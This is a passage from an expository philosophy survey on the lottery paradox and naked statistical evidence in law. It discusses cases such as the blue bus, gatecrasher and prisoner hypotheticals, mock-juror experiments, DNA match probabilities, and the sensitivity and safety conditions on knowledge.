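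It is also hard to explain how dwelling on the draw could destroy Anna's knowledge. Hawthorne tentatively prefers the explanation that it shakes her confidence. But Anna thinks she doesn't know because her evidence isn't good enough. If shaken confidence were the real cause, she would be right that she doesn't know, but only by accident.

The remaining option is to deny claim 5 and accept that Anna knows, as Hill and Schechter are inclined to do. People who accept this have to explain why she can't say so, and the Gricean explanations don't easily account for Leo's disclaimer. These people also have to reject closure for many premises. Otherwise, if ticket 418 wins Kyburg's lottery, someone who knew that each of the other 999 tickets lost could deduce, and so know, that 418 had won, even before anyone announced the result. But Ben's ten thousand scores are a reason to reject that principle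 anyway, so the second problem isn't specific to people who accept lottery knowledge.

### What people say, and why their answers shift

Claim 5 rests largely on intuition. Ebert and colleagues ran two online surveys, with 269 and 168 valid participants. In the second, participants answered questions about several lotteries. Across these cases, they said Harry knew his ticket had lost in 19 percent of their answers, and that he was justified in believing it in 90 percent. They were totally confident in 56 percent of the answers denying knowledge, compared with 20 percent of the few denying justification.

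These results broadly match earlier experiments by Turri and Ori Friedman, in which about 90 percent of participants denied knowledge and about 80 percent granted justification. The agreement about knowledge is fairly solid, but the justification figures are harder to interpret. *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox* (Nagel 2018) suggests that some participants may have thought they were being asked whether it was *practical* for the ticket holder to believe that the ticket was a loser.

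In the first survey, reminding participants that a news source can err made them judge a belief based on it more like a belief based on the odds alone. Harry's chance of winning the lottery was 1 in 14 million. When he had only the odds to go on, 83 percent of participants said that he was justified in believing he had lost. When he had watched the news and none of his numbers matched, 96 percent did. The figure was 89 percent when he had also seen a programme about television blunders and learned that there was a one-in-a-million chance that the newsreader had read out the wrong results. Among those who said he was justified, the share who were totally confident fell from 85 to 52 percent with this reminder, close to the 44 percent for the odds alone. The survey asked only about justification, and it would have been useful to ask whether participants still thought that he *knew* he had lost.

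People also take into account how the odds arose. When Harry read a reliable report that the Mafia had rigged the draw, leaving each ticket a 1 in 100 million chance, 24 percent of participants said he knew he had lost, compared with 17 percent for an ordinary lottery with the same odds. The effect was clear only among participants who had first read about a small lottery, and earlier results for similar cases conflict. In 2015, Friedman and Turri found 35 percent compared with 14 percent, but they had found no increase in experiments published a year earlier. In new experiments that Turri has since reported in Douven's book, the type of information again affected whether people ascribed knowledge.

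Vogel suggested that we start treating the chance of theft differently partway through the car puzzle. Psychologists have found that people tend either to ignore a small chance or to overrate it, and that drawing attention to it can move them from ignoring it to overrating it. At first we treat the chance of theft as zero and say that you know where your car is. After thinking about thieves, we give that chance some weight and say that you don't know the car hasn't been stolen. If we never make both judgments at the same time, they are not a counterexample to closure.

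Nagel (2011), in *The Psychological Basis of the Harman-Vogel Paradox*, explains the odd pattern of judgments as a shift between automatic thinking, which relies on quick rules of thumb, and controlled thinking, which is more systematic. Asking where your car is prompts an automatic judgment, while asking whether someone has stolen it prompts more deliberate thought. She concludes that the pattern gives us no reason to make knowledge depend on context or stakes, and that single-premise closure remains defensible.

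In her later chapter, she finds a similar instability in talk about belief. "I think this ticket will lose" sounds fine with the stress on "think", which makes the phrase a hedge. With the stress on "I", it suggests that the speaker has information others lack. So people's readiness to say such things is weak evidence for Kyburg's claim that they flatly accept that a ticket will lose.

This sort of explanation fits Anna's safari case well, because she moves from an everyday remark about money to careful thought about a lottery draw. It doesn't settle which of her two judgments is correct. It fits Ben's case less well, because he still seems to know what the score was even after someone reminds him about misprints and he is no longer judging automatically.

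## Statistical evidence in court

Anna can hedge by saying that her ticket almost certainly lost, but jurors must find the defendant liable or not liable, guilty or not guilty. They have to decide whether a high probability is enough for an unhedged statement, and someone's money or freedom depends on their decision.

### A bus in Winthrop

At about one in the morning on 6 February 1941, a woman was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, when a bus came towards her at about forty miles an hour. She turned to avoid it and hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". *Smith v. Rapid Transit Inc* (Spalding 1945), the opinion of the state's highest court, sets out the rest of her evidence. Rapid Transit had the only licence to run a bus line on Main Street, and its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a thirty-minute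 trip that included Main Street. The plaintiff was driving towards the Highlands, so the 12:45 bus would have been coming the other way at about the time of the accident.

The trial judge ordered a verdict for the company without letting the jury decide, and the higher court upheld the order. Spalding noted that private or chartered buses could also use the street, so the ownership of this one was "a matter of conjecture". Even if the "mathematical chances" somewhat favoured the plaintiff, that was not enough. Quoting an earlier case, he required the evidence to produce "actual belief" in the minds of the tribunal, even if some doubts remained. In an example from that earlier case, the fact that only a minority of men die of cancer would not justify a finding that a particular man died of something else.

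The words "perhaps" and "somewhat" suggest that the plaintiff had barely reached 50 percent, which would make this an ordinary case of weak evidence. The cancer example suggests that even a comfortable majority would not have helped her, and most later writers have focused on this more interesting idea.

Laurence Tribe added a percentage and a blue bus to the facts of the real case in *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), an article critical of the use of probability theory in trials. His version leaves out the licence and the timetable, which at least concerned that street at that hour, so it is a cleaner example of naked statistical evidence than the original lawsuit.

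Tribe also suggested a reason to rule against the plaintiff that has nothing to do with knowledge. If she offers only the company's market share and can't explain why she has nothing better, the jury may suspect that further evidence would have hurt her case, and the probability that the company was responsible may fall below one half. This could well apply to the real plaintiff, who might have tried to question the driver of the 12:45 bus. But philosophers usually stipulate that no other evidence exists, and even then many people feel that the company should not have to pay.

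### Gatecrashers and prisoners

L. Jonathan Cohen in 1977 and Charles Nesson in 1979 each devised a case similar to the blue bus case. The encyclopedia entry *Legal Probabilism* calls both paradoxes of legal proof.

In Cohen's example, 499 people pay to enter a rodeo, but the organisers count 1,000 people in the seats. They issued no tickets and nobody saw who climbed over the fence. They sue one spectator for the price of admission. Since 501 of the 1,000 didn't pay, the probability that he is a gatecrasher is 0.501.

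In Nesson's criminal case, twenty-five prisoners are in a yard with a guard. A witness, too far away to tell the prisoners apart, sees one of them hide while the other twenty-four attack the guard. The prosecutor charges one of the twenty-five but has no evidence about what he in particular did. The probability that he took part is 24/25, or 0.96.

*Recent work on the proof paradox* (Ross, 2020), a survey of the debate, gives a third example, adapted from Smith. During a riot, people carry a hundred televisions out of a shop, but only one has been paid for. The police stop Joel, who is carrying one of them, and he says he is the customer who paid.

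| Case | Probability against the defendant | Legal standard | Probability the standard seems to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gatecrasher | 0.501 | More likely than not | Above 0.5 |
| Blue bus | 0.80 | More likely than not | Above 0.5 |
| Prisoner | 0.96 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Above about 0.9 |
| Television | 0.99 | Beyond reasonable doubt | Above about 0.9 |

The figure of 0.9 is Ross's rough suggestion. Anyone who wants a higher figure can add prisoners to the yard, just as one can add tickets to a lottery. Under legal probabilism, the view that the standards of proof are simply probability thresholds, all four defendants would lose.

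Cohen pointed out that if the organisers sued everybody, they would win all 1,000 cases and collect admission fees from 499 people who had already paid. Likewise, a prosecutor could convict all twenty-five prisoners while knowing that one of them was hiding. Both are versions of Kyburg's paradox, because each verdict passes the threshold but together the verdicts contradict what everyone involved knows.

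A legal probabilist can fairly defend these results, although they look absurd. If the court ruled for every spectator, it would make 501 mistakes, whereas ruling against them all makes 499. Courts that rely on eyewitnesses also convict innocent people, at a rate they could estimate in advance. The yard case is unusual in that everyone knows exactly how many of the twenty-five verdicts would be wrong. But it is hard to see why this should matter to a single prisoner, whose risk of a wrongful conviction would be the same if the number were only an average.

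### Mock jurors and Mrs Prob's dog

Gary Wells (1992) tested whether ordinary people share the lawyers' reluctance. Tripp (2010), in *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, an undergraduate thesis that reuses his materials, describes the design. Mock jurors read that a bus had swerved and killed a dog belonging to a Mrs Prob, who was colour-blind and couldn't say what colour the bus was. Only the Blue Bus Company and the Grey Bus Company used the road. Different groups then read different evidence:

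- In one version, an official testified that the Blue Bus Company accounted for 80 percent of the bus traffic on the road.
- In another, an investigator compared the tyre tracks on the dog with every bus in the county. They matched 80 percent of the Blue Bus Company's buses and 20 percent of the Grey Bus Company's. The two fleets were the same size.
- In a third, an attendant at a weigh station ten minutes down the road had written "blue bus" in his log ten minutes before the accident. His records showed that he wrote down the wrong colour 20 percent of the time, for blue and grey buses alike.

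The jurors gave a verdict and estimated the probability that a blue bus had killed the dog. Their estimates were well above one half and about the same whichever evidence they had read. But few of those who had read only the base rates found the company liable, while far more of those who had read about the attendant did. Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, describe the result as a difference between an 80 percent chance that the defendant did it and evidence that is 80 percent reliable.

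The jurors agreed that the company was probably responsible and still declined to hold it liable, so misunderstanding the statistics does not fully explain their decision. Participants in the lottery survey similarly agreed that Harry was justified but denied that he knew. The bus that hit the dog left the tyre tracks, so they are evidence about this accident in a way that the company's share of traffic isn't. Yet they influenced the jurors much less than the attendant's log did, which suggests that a connection with the event is not enough for people, and may not be what they are looking for at all.

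Wells's explanation was that evidence influences a verdict only if a juror who rejects the verdict must also reject the evidence. A juror who thinks a grey bus killed the dog must think the attendant's entry was wrong, assuming he weighed that bus. But the same juror can accept the testimony about the traffic or the tyres, because a grey bus could have been on the road and could have had matching tyres.

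Niedermeier and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested several explanations. Tripp reads their results as refuting Wells's explanation. They also tested whether jurors prefer to rely on another human being. In one condition, a computer program instead of a witness concluded that the Blue Bus Company was responsible, and participants accepted its conclusion just as readily. The best-supported explanation was that jurors acquit when they can easily imagine that the defendant is innocent, though measures of what participants imagined only partly accounted for their verdicts.

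Tripp asked 152 psychology students to remember a sequence of either two or seven colours while they judged the case. The longer sequence was meant to interfere with deliberate thinking. She found some support for the view that people reach verdicts by deliberate thought and estimate probabilities more automatically. The evidence is only suggestive, since the students were spread over sixteen conditions, but it makes the reluctance to base verdicts on statistics a little harder to dismiss as a gut reaction.

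### Moss's knowledge account of legal proof

In *Knowledge and Legal Proof*, Sarah Moss proposes that legal proof requires knowledge. On her view, a prosecutor proves guilt beyond reasonable doubt only if the jurors can come to know that the defendant is guilty.

On this account, a reasonable doubt is a possibility of innocence that the jurors must rule out before they can know that the defendant is guilty. In Nesson's yard, an obvious possibility is that the defendant was the prisoner who hid. The 0.96 probability of guilt makes this unlikely, but nothing the witness saw rules it out, and the same would be true if the yard held a thousand prisoners. Testimony from a guard who recognised the defendant's face during the attack could rule out that possibility, even if such guards are sometimes mistaken.

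On this account, a verdict also resembles an assertion under the knowledge norm. A juror who voted to convict while saying "He's guilty, but I don't know whether he did it" would sound strange, and the other jurors could reasonably tell her to change her vote.

Civil cases are harder for the account to explain. Courts accept the word of a witness who is right 70 percent of the time, but it would be a stretch to say that the jury then *knows* whose bus it was. Moss therefore requires only what she calls probabilistic knowledge in civil cases, which means the jurors must know that the defendant is more likely than not to be liable.

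This seems to let statistics alone prove the case against the Blue Bus Company. If Anna knows that her ticket probably lost, the jurors should also know that the bus probably belonged to the company. Moss's answer relies on a moral claim from her book *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), that when we judge a person from statistics, we often ought to keep in mind that this person may be an exception. A juror who takes that possibility seriously and can't rule it out doesn't know even that the bus probably belonged to the company.

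This is plausible for the spectator at the rodeo, who can complain that the organisers treated him as just another member of the crowd, but less plausible for a bus company. Moss also needs to explain why jurors may disregard the possibility that a witness made a mistake, since defence lawyers often raise it. The lawyer in Wells's experiment told the jurors exactly how often the attendant was wrong, and many of them still found the company liable.

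The best-known objection is that if proof requires knowledge, no innocent person has ever been proven guilty, however strong the evidence against them, because nobody can know something false. A reviewer for Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, calls this a central challenge and notes that Moss largely concedes the point. The concession may be less damaging than it seems. Most people would tell an exonerated man that the prosecutor only seemed to have proved his guilt, and that the jurors who believed the prosecutor had a good excuse, just as Ben does when he repeats a misprint.

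But courts also need a notion of proof that they can apply without knowing the truth. An American appeal court reviewing a conviction asks whether a reasonable juror could have reached it on the evidence. If so, the jurors did their legal duty, even if the defendant later turns out to be innocent. Calling their verdict an excusable breach of the standard of proof doesn't fit that practice very well.

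Michael Blome-Tillmann, another defender of a link between knowledge and proof, agrees that requiring courts to know would be too demanding. He proposes, roughly, that it must be sufficiently *probable* that the court knows. Suppose a witness is right 80 percent of the time and her testimony gives the jurors knowledge whenever she is right. Then the probability that they know is 0.8, and they may find the company liable even though she could be wrong. A market share of 80 percent never gives them knowledge, so in the blue bus case the probability that they know is zero. The proposal therefore permits honest mistakes but still excludes the bare statistic. However, it depends on the assumption that a witness who is wrong one time in five can give anybody knowledge, which looks doubtful when the jurors are aware of her record.

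Enoch and colleagues think that courts shouldn't care about knowledge at all, and instead defend the suspicion of statistics by its effect on people's incentives. If a court rejects market-share evidence in a hundred cases like the blue bus, it will leave about eighty plaintiffs without compensation from the company that hit them. Moss replies, at least for criminal trials, that defendants have a right not to be convicted unless the jury knows they are guilty. Such a right could justify some loss of accuracy, since most people already accept that it is better to let several guilty people go than to punish an innocent one. In a civil case, the plaintiff has a claim too, so it is less clear why the defendant's right should prevail.

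### Why a court is not in Anna's position

Lewis Ross's *Rehabilitating Statistical Evidence* challenges an assumption behind most of these arguments, that standards for individual believers also apply to courts. A person who has only statistics can believe that the defendant is *probably* guilty and act with suitable caution, but a court must either treat the defendant as guilty without qualification or release him entirely. If the reason for criticising Leo is that he could have said "almost certainly", the same criticism doesn't apply to a court, because it can't give a qualified verdict.

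Ross concludes that a legal system's broader aims sometimes make it appropriate to rely on bare statistics. In his survey, he asks whether relying on them might be easier to defend in prosecutions for sexual crimes, where conviction rates are persistently low. A rule against such evidence in these cases would leave many victims without any prospect of a conviction. He thinks it implausible that courts should always accept statistics, because figures about race or sex, for example, could contribute to the oppression of a group.

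A defender of the knowledge account can reply that acquittal already works as a hedge. A jury that finds a prisoner not guilty only declines to say that he attacked the guard, as Anna can decline to say that her ticket lost. It doesn't declare that he hid in the shed. This seems right about criminal trials, where the law deliberately favours the defendant. The reply is weaker in civil cases, where somebody must bear the cost of the accident and refusing to decide leaves it with the plaintiff. Ross thinks that the criminal and civil standards have different justifications, so there may be no single answer for both.

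### How averse the law really is

Allen and Smiciklas (2022), in *The Law's Aversion to Naked Statistics and Other Mistakes*, argue that American courts want reliable evidence and have no general aversion to bare statistics, though much of this debate assumes that courts reject them. In their view, *Smith* was an insignificant case that the plaintiff lost because her evidence was poor. They note that in 2014 the same Massachusetts court called fingerprint identification "necessarily probabilistic" and held that it was enough to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

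Some of their other examples are closer to the lottery. In *Turner v. United States* (1970), the Supreme Court allowed jurors to infer that a defendant's heroin had been smuggled into the country, because the vast majority of heroin in the United States was imported. Federal courts have also upheld mail fraud convictions when the only evidence that the mail had been used was that the office normally sent such documents by post. In one of these cases, the witness admitted that the staff might not always have followed the practice.

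Ross counts a case as resting on purely statistical evidence if statistics are the only support for one essential claim. Both kinds of conviction qualify, because nobody had traced the particular packet of heroin or seen the particular letter. It would be odd to conclude that the jurors knew about the packet while Anna doesn't know about her ticket.

These examples don't fully resolve the puzzle. In Nesson's prison yard hypothetical, the statistic would have to show that the defendant committed the act, while in *Turner* the defendant already had the heroin and the statistic concerned where it came from. Jurors may find it easier to rely on a frequency for a detail of the offence than for the identity of the offender. Reliability alone also doesn't distinguish market-share evidence from eyewitness testimony, since the count of buses may be perfectly accurate.

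### DNA matches

Courts rely on statistics to identify offenders when they convict on DNA. In a cold hit, police match DNA from a crime to a profile already on file, and the match may be the only evidence against the person. The Irish Supreme Court upheld a conviction of this kind in *Wilson v DPP* (2017), and Allen and Smiciklas cite American courts that have accepted DNA as sufficient on its own. Some jurisdictions don't accept it as sufficient, and Ross finds no legal consensus.

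An expert in *Wilson* put the chance that a random unrelated person would have the same profile at one in a thousand million. This is not the chance that the defendant is innocent. Suppose that, besides him, $N$ other people could have left the sample, that each of them was as likely as he was to have done so before the test, and that each would match by coincidence with probability $p$. Ignoring relatives and laboratory errors, the probability that he left it, given that he matches, is

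$$\frac{1}{1 + Np}.$$

With five million other people and the match probability from *Wilson*, the probability that the defendant is the source is about 0.995. With a match probability of one in ten million, it is only about 0.67, because there is a fair chance that someone else in the population also matches. So without other evidence to narrow the pool of possible sources, a match that sounds overwhelming can fall well short of the criminal standard.

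It is doubtful whether a match is *naked* statistical evidence. Wells used the term for evidence that existed before the event or independently of it. A market share fits this description, but whoever left the sample at the scene did so during the crime or close to it. The comparison could also have cleared the defendant, whereas the count of prisoners in the yard could not have cleared any of them.

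A match and a market share differ greatly in their *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The Blue Bus Company's share of the traffic would be the same whichever company's bus hit the dog, so its likelihood ratio is 1. A match is certain or nearly certain if the defendant left the sample, and has a probability of one in a thousand million if a stranger did, so its likelihood ratio is about a thousand million.

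Allen and Smiciklas consider the distinction pointless. They argue that nobody disputes that someone left the DNA, and that whether the defendant left it depends entirely on how common the profile is in the population. They are right that the strength of a match depends on the profile's frequency. If another man has the same profile, the evidence is equally good against both of them. But the frequency would be no use to the prosecutor without the comparison, which is specific to this sample and this defendant.

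The tyre tracks in Wells's experiment, like a DNA match, are evidence left by the source itself, in this case the bus that hit the dog. Their likelihood ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.2, or 4. The attendant's log has the same ratio, yet jurors were much more willing to act on it. The likelihood ratio therefore distinguishes a DNA match from a market share, but it doesn't fully explain the reluctance Wells found. Courts may accept DNA partly because a one-in-a-billion coincidence is much harder to imagine than a grey bus with tyres that match the tracks.

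A DNA match, even a correct one, also doesn't show how the DNA got there. Allen and Smiciklas describe a 2010 case in which investigators found a drop of a murdered woman's blood on the shoe of the man she had recently left. The two had lived together for a long time, and there was no evidence of when or how the blood got on his shoe. The court held that the evidence was insufficient.

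## Sensitivity and safety

Many philosophers think Ben's belief differs from Anna's in much the way that a DNA comparison, which can clear a suspect, differs from a count of the prisoners in a yard, which can't. If the Bulls had lost, Ben's newspaper would almost certainly have reported a loss, and he wouldn't believe that they won. If Anna's ticket had won, she would still believe that it had lost, because she would have the same odds to go on.

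### Two tests for a belief

A belief is *sensitive* if the person would not have held it had it been false. Robert Nozick made this condition central to his theory of knowledge in 1981. Enoch and colleagues require only that the person would "most probably" not have held the belief. To apply the test, we consider the closest possible worlds in which the belief is false and check whether the person still holds it, usually assuming that they form it in the same way. The weaker condition matters because the newspaper might misprint the score in some of the worlds in which the Bulls lose. Those worlds are improbable, but they may be no more distant than the ones in which the Bulls lose and the newspaper prints the correct score.

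A belief is *safe* if, formed in the same way, it could not easily have been false. To test this, we look at the worlds close to the actual one in which the person forms the belief in the same way, and check whether it is true in them. Ochoa Echeverria (2024), in *Lotteries and the Roads to Knowledge Failure*, distinguishes two questions that any such definition must answer: how close a world must be to count, and in how many of those worlds the belief may be false.

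A belief can be safe without being sensitive, although the two conditions sound alike. It is sensitive if "if it were false, she wouldn't believe it" is true of the person who holds it, and safe if "if she believed it, it would be true" is. Enoch and Spectre, in *Sensitivity, Safety, and the Law*, describe someone looking at a red table under lighting that would make a table of any colour look red. Her belief that the table is red is insensitive, because she would still hold it if the table were another colour. Now suppose that, unknown to her, a law forbids tables of other colours under such lighting. A table of another colour is then a distant possibility, so her belief is safe.

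The table below applies both tests to Anna, to Ben and to a court whose only evidence is either the 70 percent market share or the 70 percent reliable witness. All four beliefs are assumed to be true, since a false belief can't be sensitive or safe.

| Belief and grounds | Sensitive? | Safe? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna's ticket lost (the odds) | No | No, if a win counts as close |
| The Bulls won (Ben's newspaper) | Yes | Yes, if a misprint counts as distant |
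| It was a Blue Bus Company bus (market share) | No | Depends on how easily a red bus could have caused the accident |
| It was a Blue Bus Company bus (witness) | Yes | Apparently not |

### What the witness would have said

The sensitivity test agrees with most people's judgments in all four cases. If a red bus had caused the accident, the Blue Bus Company would still run 70 percent of the buses, and a court relying on that figure would still have found against it. But the witness would probably have said the bus was red. Enoch and colleagues think this difference explains why people distrust market-share evidence, and they see it as an advantage that the same explanation applies outside the law, to lotteries.

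They claim only that a sensitive belief is better, other things being equal, than an insensitive one, not that knowledge always requires sensitivity. They also deny that courts should value sensitivity for its own sake. They argue that if you had to choose a legal system for your children to live under, you would choose the one less likely to convict them wrongly, even if its verdicts were less often sensitive.

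They think sensitivity matters to courts indirectly, through incentives. Suppose John is standing outside a stadium that nearly everyone is entering without paying. If courts convict on the proportion of gatecrashers, they will convict John whether or not he buys a ticket, so the threat of punishment gives him no reason to buy one. The law can deter him only if he can truly say, "If I pay, they won't punish me." At his trial, the same fact is put as "if he had paid, we wouldn't have punished him", which is the sensitivity test applied to the verdict.

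In practice, this matters more in some cases than in others. Chiao (2023), in *Algorithmic Decision-making, Statistical Evidence and the Rule of Law*, points out that many people don't know how courts use evidence, and that fear of punishment is only one reason for obeying the law. Enoch and Fisher themselves propose, in *Sense and "Sensitivity"*, that the admissibility of statistical evidence should depend on the type of offence.

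### The same idea in probabilities

We can also express the difference between the witness and the market share without possible worlds. Let $C$ be the claim that the bus belonged to the Blue Bus Company, and suppose that the witness is right 70 percent of the time whichever company's bus she sees. Her likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{P(\text{she says } C \mid C)}{P(\text{she says } C \mid \neg C)} = \frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 2.3.$$

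The market share, with its likelihood ratio of 1, contributes to the calculation only as the *prior*, the probability of $C$ before the court hears any evidence about this accident. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

If the court has only the market share, the odds are $(0.7/0.3) \times 1$. If it has only the witness and the two fleets are the same size, the odds are $1 \times (0.7/0.3)$. Both give a probability of 70 percent, which comes entirely from the prior in the first case and entirely from the evidence in the second.

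The two cases stop matching when the fleets differ in size. Suppose the Blue Bus Company runs only 20 percent of the buses and the witness says the bus was theirs. The odds that she is right are $0.25 \times 2.3$, or a probability of about 37 percent, so the bus was probably red despite her testimony. If the company runs 70 percent of the buses, the same testimony raises the probability to about 84 percent. Testimony from a witness who is right 70 percent of the time therefore doesn't always make her claim 70 percent probable.

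The same calculation distinguishes Anna from Carla, who read the raffle result in the newspaper. Before Carla opened the paper, the odds that she had lost were 99 to 1. A paper with one misprint in ten thousand has a likelihood ratio of about 10,000, which raises those odds to about a million to one. Anna's odds of having lost are ten times higher, but they come entirely from the prior, because she has no evidence that would probably have been different if she had won.

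### Should probability replace possible worlds?

Chiao argues that we can understand tracking the truth in terms of probability instead of possible worlds. A belief either passes or fails the sensitivity test, depending on a single alternative to a single case. Chiao would rather ask how well a procedure separates true claims from false ones over many cases. This ability comes in degrees, and he calls it *diagnosticity* because doctors assess medical tests in a similar way.

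The share of positive results that are right also depends on how common the condition is in the population. Suppose a test detects 90 percent of the people who have a condition and clears 80 percent of those who don't. If 100 people in a population of 1,000 have the condition, the test gives 90 true positives and 180 false ones, so only a third of the positive results are right. If 300 people have it, the test gives 270 true positives and 140 false ones, so about two thirds are right. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, in both populations.

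Chiao applies this to a yard in which 99 of 100 prisoners attacked a guard. The rule "anyone who was in the yard is guilty" catches all the attackers but clears nobody. If the police instead begin by suspecting the whole town, including 9,900 people outside the prison, the same rule clears all 9,900 and wrongly labels only one person guilty. Measured this way, presence in the yard is excellent evidence. Chiao admits that clearing people whom nobody seriously suspected does not count in a rule's favor, so the result depends on what the police knew at the start. The likelihood ratio also depends on this knowledge. It is 1 for someone who knows that the suspect was in the yard, and 9,901 for someone who knows only that he was in town.

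Chiao's proposal makes sense for choosing between legal procedures. Convicting all 100 prisoners would produce one wrongful conviction, while acquitting them all would let 99 attackers go. Which outcome is worse depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, and we can't determine that from a counterfactual about one prisoner.

It explains less well why Anna doesn't seem to know. Over many cases, relying on the odds produces far fewer errors than relying on Ben's newspaper. Chiao can accept this because he is concerned with accurate verdicts and takes no position on whether knowledge requires sensitivity. For a probabilistic explanation of the difference between Anna and Ben, the likelihood ratio is better than the total number of errors. But even the likelihood ratio doesn't fit every judgment about evidence, as Wells's experiment with the tyre tracks showed.

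### Misprints and rubbish bags

If knowledge requires sensitivity, closure fails. Ben's belief that the Bulls won is sensitive, but his belief that the paper hasn't misprinted a Bulls defeat as a win is not, because he wouldn't notice such a misprint. So he could know that the Bulls won, deduce that the paper hasn't made this mistake, and still not know that it hasn't. Nozick accepted consequences like this, but many philosophers regard them as a reason to reject his theory.

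The sensitivity condition gives a result that is harder to accept in Ernest Sosa's rubbish chute example. A man drops a bag of rubbish down a chute, and a minute later he believes that it is in the basement. He seems to know this. But if the bag had snagged on the way down, he would have heard nothing and would still believe that it had arrived, so his belief is insensitive. Much of what people know by induction is like this. Someone who put milk in the fridge this morning believes that it is still cold, and she would believe the same if the fridge had broken down an hour ago.

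Likelihood ratios don't help here, because the man has the same evidence whether the bag arrives or snags. Like Anna, he expects the likely outcome and would have the same evidence if the unlikely one had occurred. Yet he seems to know the outcome, and she doesn't.

Enoch and Spectre are willing to accept the example. They compare their view to the claim that smoking causes cancer, which a single healthy smoker doesn't refute. They also doubt that anyone will find a version of sensitivity that avoids all the counterexamples. This is a fair defence of the claim that sensitivity often matters, but it doesn't explain the comparison between the bag and the ticket, which is much like the one between Ben and Anna that sensitivity was supposed to explain.

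### Pardo's criticism and what to hold fixed

The legal scholar Michael Pardo used similar cases to argue that sensitivity has no place in the law of evidence. In one, which Enoch and Spectre quote in their reply to him, a defendant is guilty if he possessed at least 500 grams of a drug. A chemist testifies that he had more than a kilogram. Her method is good, but it tends to overestimate by up to a gram. Pardo argues that in the closest world in which the defendant is innocent, he has just under 500 grams, and the chemist wrongly testifies that he had at least 500. Her testimony would then be insensitive, although there is nothing wrong with it.

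Enoch and Spectre reply that the closest possible world needn't be the one in which the weight is closest to the actual weight. If the defendant hadn't had a kilogram, he might have had nothing, because smaller amounts weren't worth the risk. Or the drug might come in 200-gram packets, in which case he would probably have had 400 or 600 grams. They give a similar answer to Pardo's second case, in which a video shows a man dropping a container of poison down a pipe that leads to a lake. A hook in the pipe could conceivably have caught the container, but if the man hadn't polluted the lake, he might instead have disposed of the poison elsewhere, and the video would have shown something different.

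Enoch and Spectre are right that Pardo needs to say more about what would otherwise have happened, but he can add that the dealer always carries either a kilogram or 499.5 grams. They predict that the chemist's testimony will then seem problematic. This is hard to believe, because an error of one gram makes no difference to a finding of more than a kilogram, whatever the dealer carries on other days.

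In other counterexamples, naked statistical evidence passes the sensitivity test. In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann describes Sarah, who is walking to the pub to watch a match when she sees people climbing into the stadium and joins them. The only evidence against her is a photograph of her inside and the fact that 70 percent of the crowd didn't pay. If she hadn't gatecrashed, she would have been in the pub and nobody would have sued her, so a verdict against her is sensitive. Yet the evidence seems no better than in the usual gatecrasher case. In another example, Hannah is the first person over the fence and everyone else copies her, so without her there would have been no gatecrashers and no lawsuit.

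Blome-Tillmann's next objection concerns the word "actually". Suppose John gatecrashed. Then "John *actually* gatecrashed", read as a claim about this world, is true in every possible world, so a belief in it automatically counts as sensitive. A court that required sensitivity could then find John liable for actually gatecrashing, but not for gatecrashing.

He also raises the problem of wrongful convictions that Moss's knowledge account faces, since a false verdict can't be sensitive or safe.

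Enoch and Spectre answer cases like Sarah's by holding the offence and the trial fixed. The court should ask what it would have decided if Sarah had been on trial but innocent, because what would have happened without a trial doesn't concern the jurors. On that version of the test, the verdict against her is insensitive. In Hannah's case, if the court knows that others followed her, the size of the crowd really is evidence against her, and if it doesn't know, it should also hold the percentage of gatecrashers fixed.

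This is a reasonable way to apply the test to trials. However, Enoch and Spectre admit that the test doesn't determine what to hold fixed, and they decide partly by asking which choice gives the result that statistical evidence is suspicious. The more often they have to do this, the less sensitivity explains the suspicion. The choice also affects the rubbish chute case. If we don't hold fixed that the man dropped the bag, then in the closest world in which it isn't in the basement he may never have dropped it, in which case his belief is sensitive after all. But it would be odd to hold the trial fixed and not the drop.

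### Pritchard's two bombs

Safety seems to handle the rubbish chute case better. If the bag could not easily have snagged, it doesn't matter what the man would have believed if it had. But to explain Anna's case, a defender of safety has to show that a one-in-ten-million event could easily have happened.

Pritchard (2018), in *Legal risk, legal evidence and the arithmetic of criminal justice*, argues for this with an example of two bombs. The first will explode if a particular set of numbers comes up in the next national lottery, which has odds of 14 million to one. The second will explode only if the weakest horse wins the Grand National by at least ten furlongs, the worst team left in the FA Cup beats the best by at least ten goals, and the Queen spontaneously speaks a sentence of Polish in her next public speech. Pritchard stipulates that the odds of this are also 14 million to one. He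 thinks the first bomb is a much greater risk because it will go off if "a few coloured balls" fall in a certain way, whereas the second requires a series of far-fetched events.

On this view, Anna could easily have won, so her belief that she lost is unsafe. Likewise, a legal system might convict very few innocent people and still convict some defendants when it could easily have been wrong.

Safety also fits better with closure. If a belief is true in every close world, so is anything that follows from it. But this leads to an unwelcome result in Anna's safari puzzle. She could easily have won the lottery and been able to afford a safari, so her belief that she can't afford one is unsafe too.

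Pritchard says that when closeness and probability differ, people judge risk by closeness. For example, people accept that they are more likely to be injured in a car than on a train, yet don't regard driving as especially risky. This is weak support because he also mentions that drivers overestimate their skill and their control over events. If anything, the example seems to count against him, since a moment's inattention can be enough to cause a car crash. The bomb example is more persuasive, although it is hard to believe that the odds against the second bomb going off are only 14 million to one. Someone who fully accepted that stipulation would have little reason to pay to swap the first bomb for the second.

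### Why a misprint isn't just as close

A misprint can result from a single slip at a keyboard, which is no bigger a change than a few lottery balls falling differently. If closeness depends on how much has to change, it seems that Ben's paper could easily have been wrong. Enoch and Spectre, following Kvanvig, make the same point about the chute. A snag and a lottery win are both unlikely, and both need only a small change, so neither probability nor the size of the change seems to make the win close and the snag distant.

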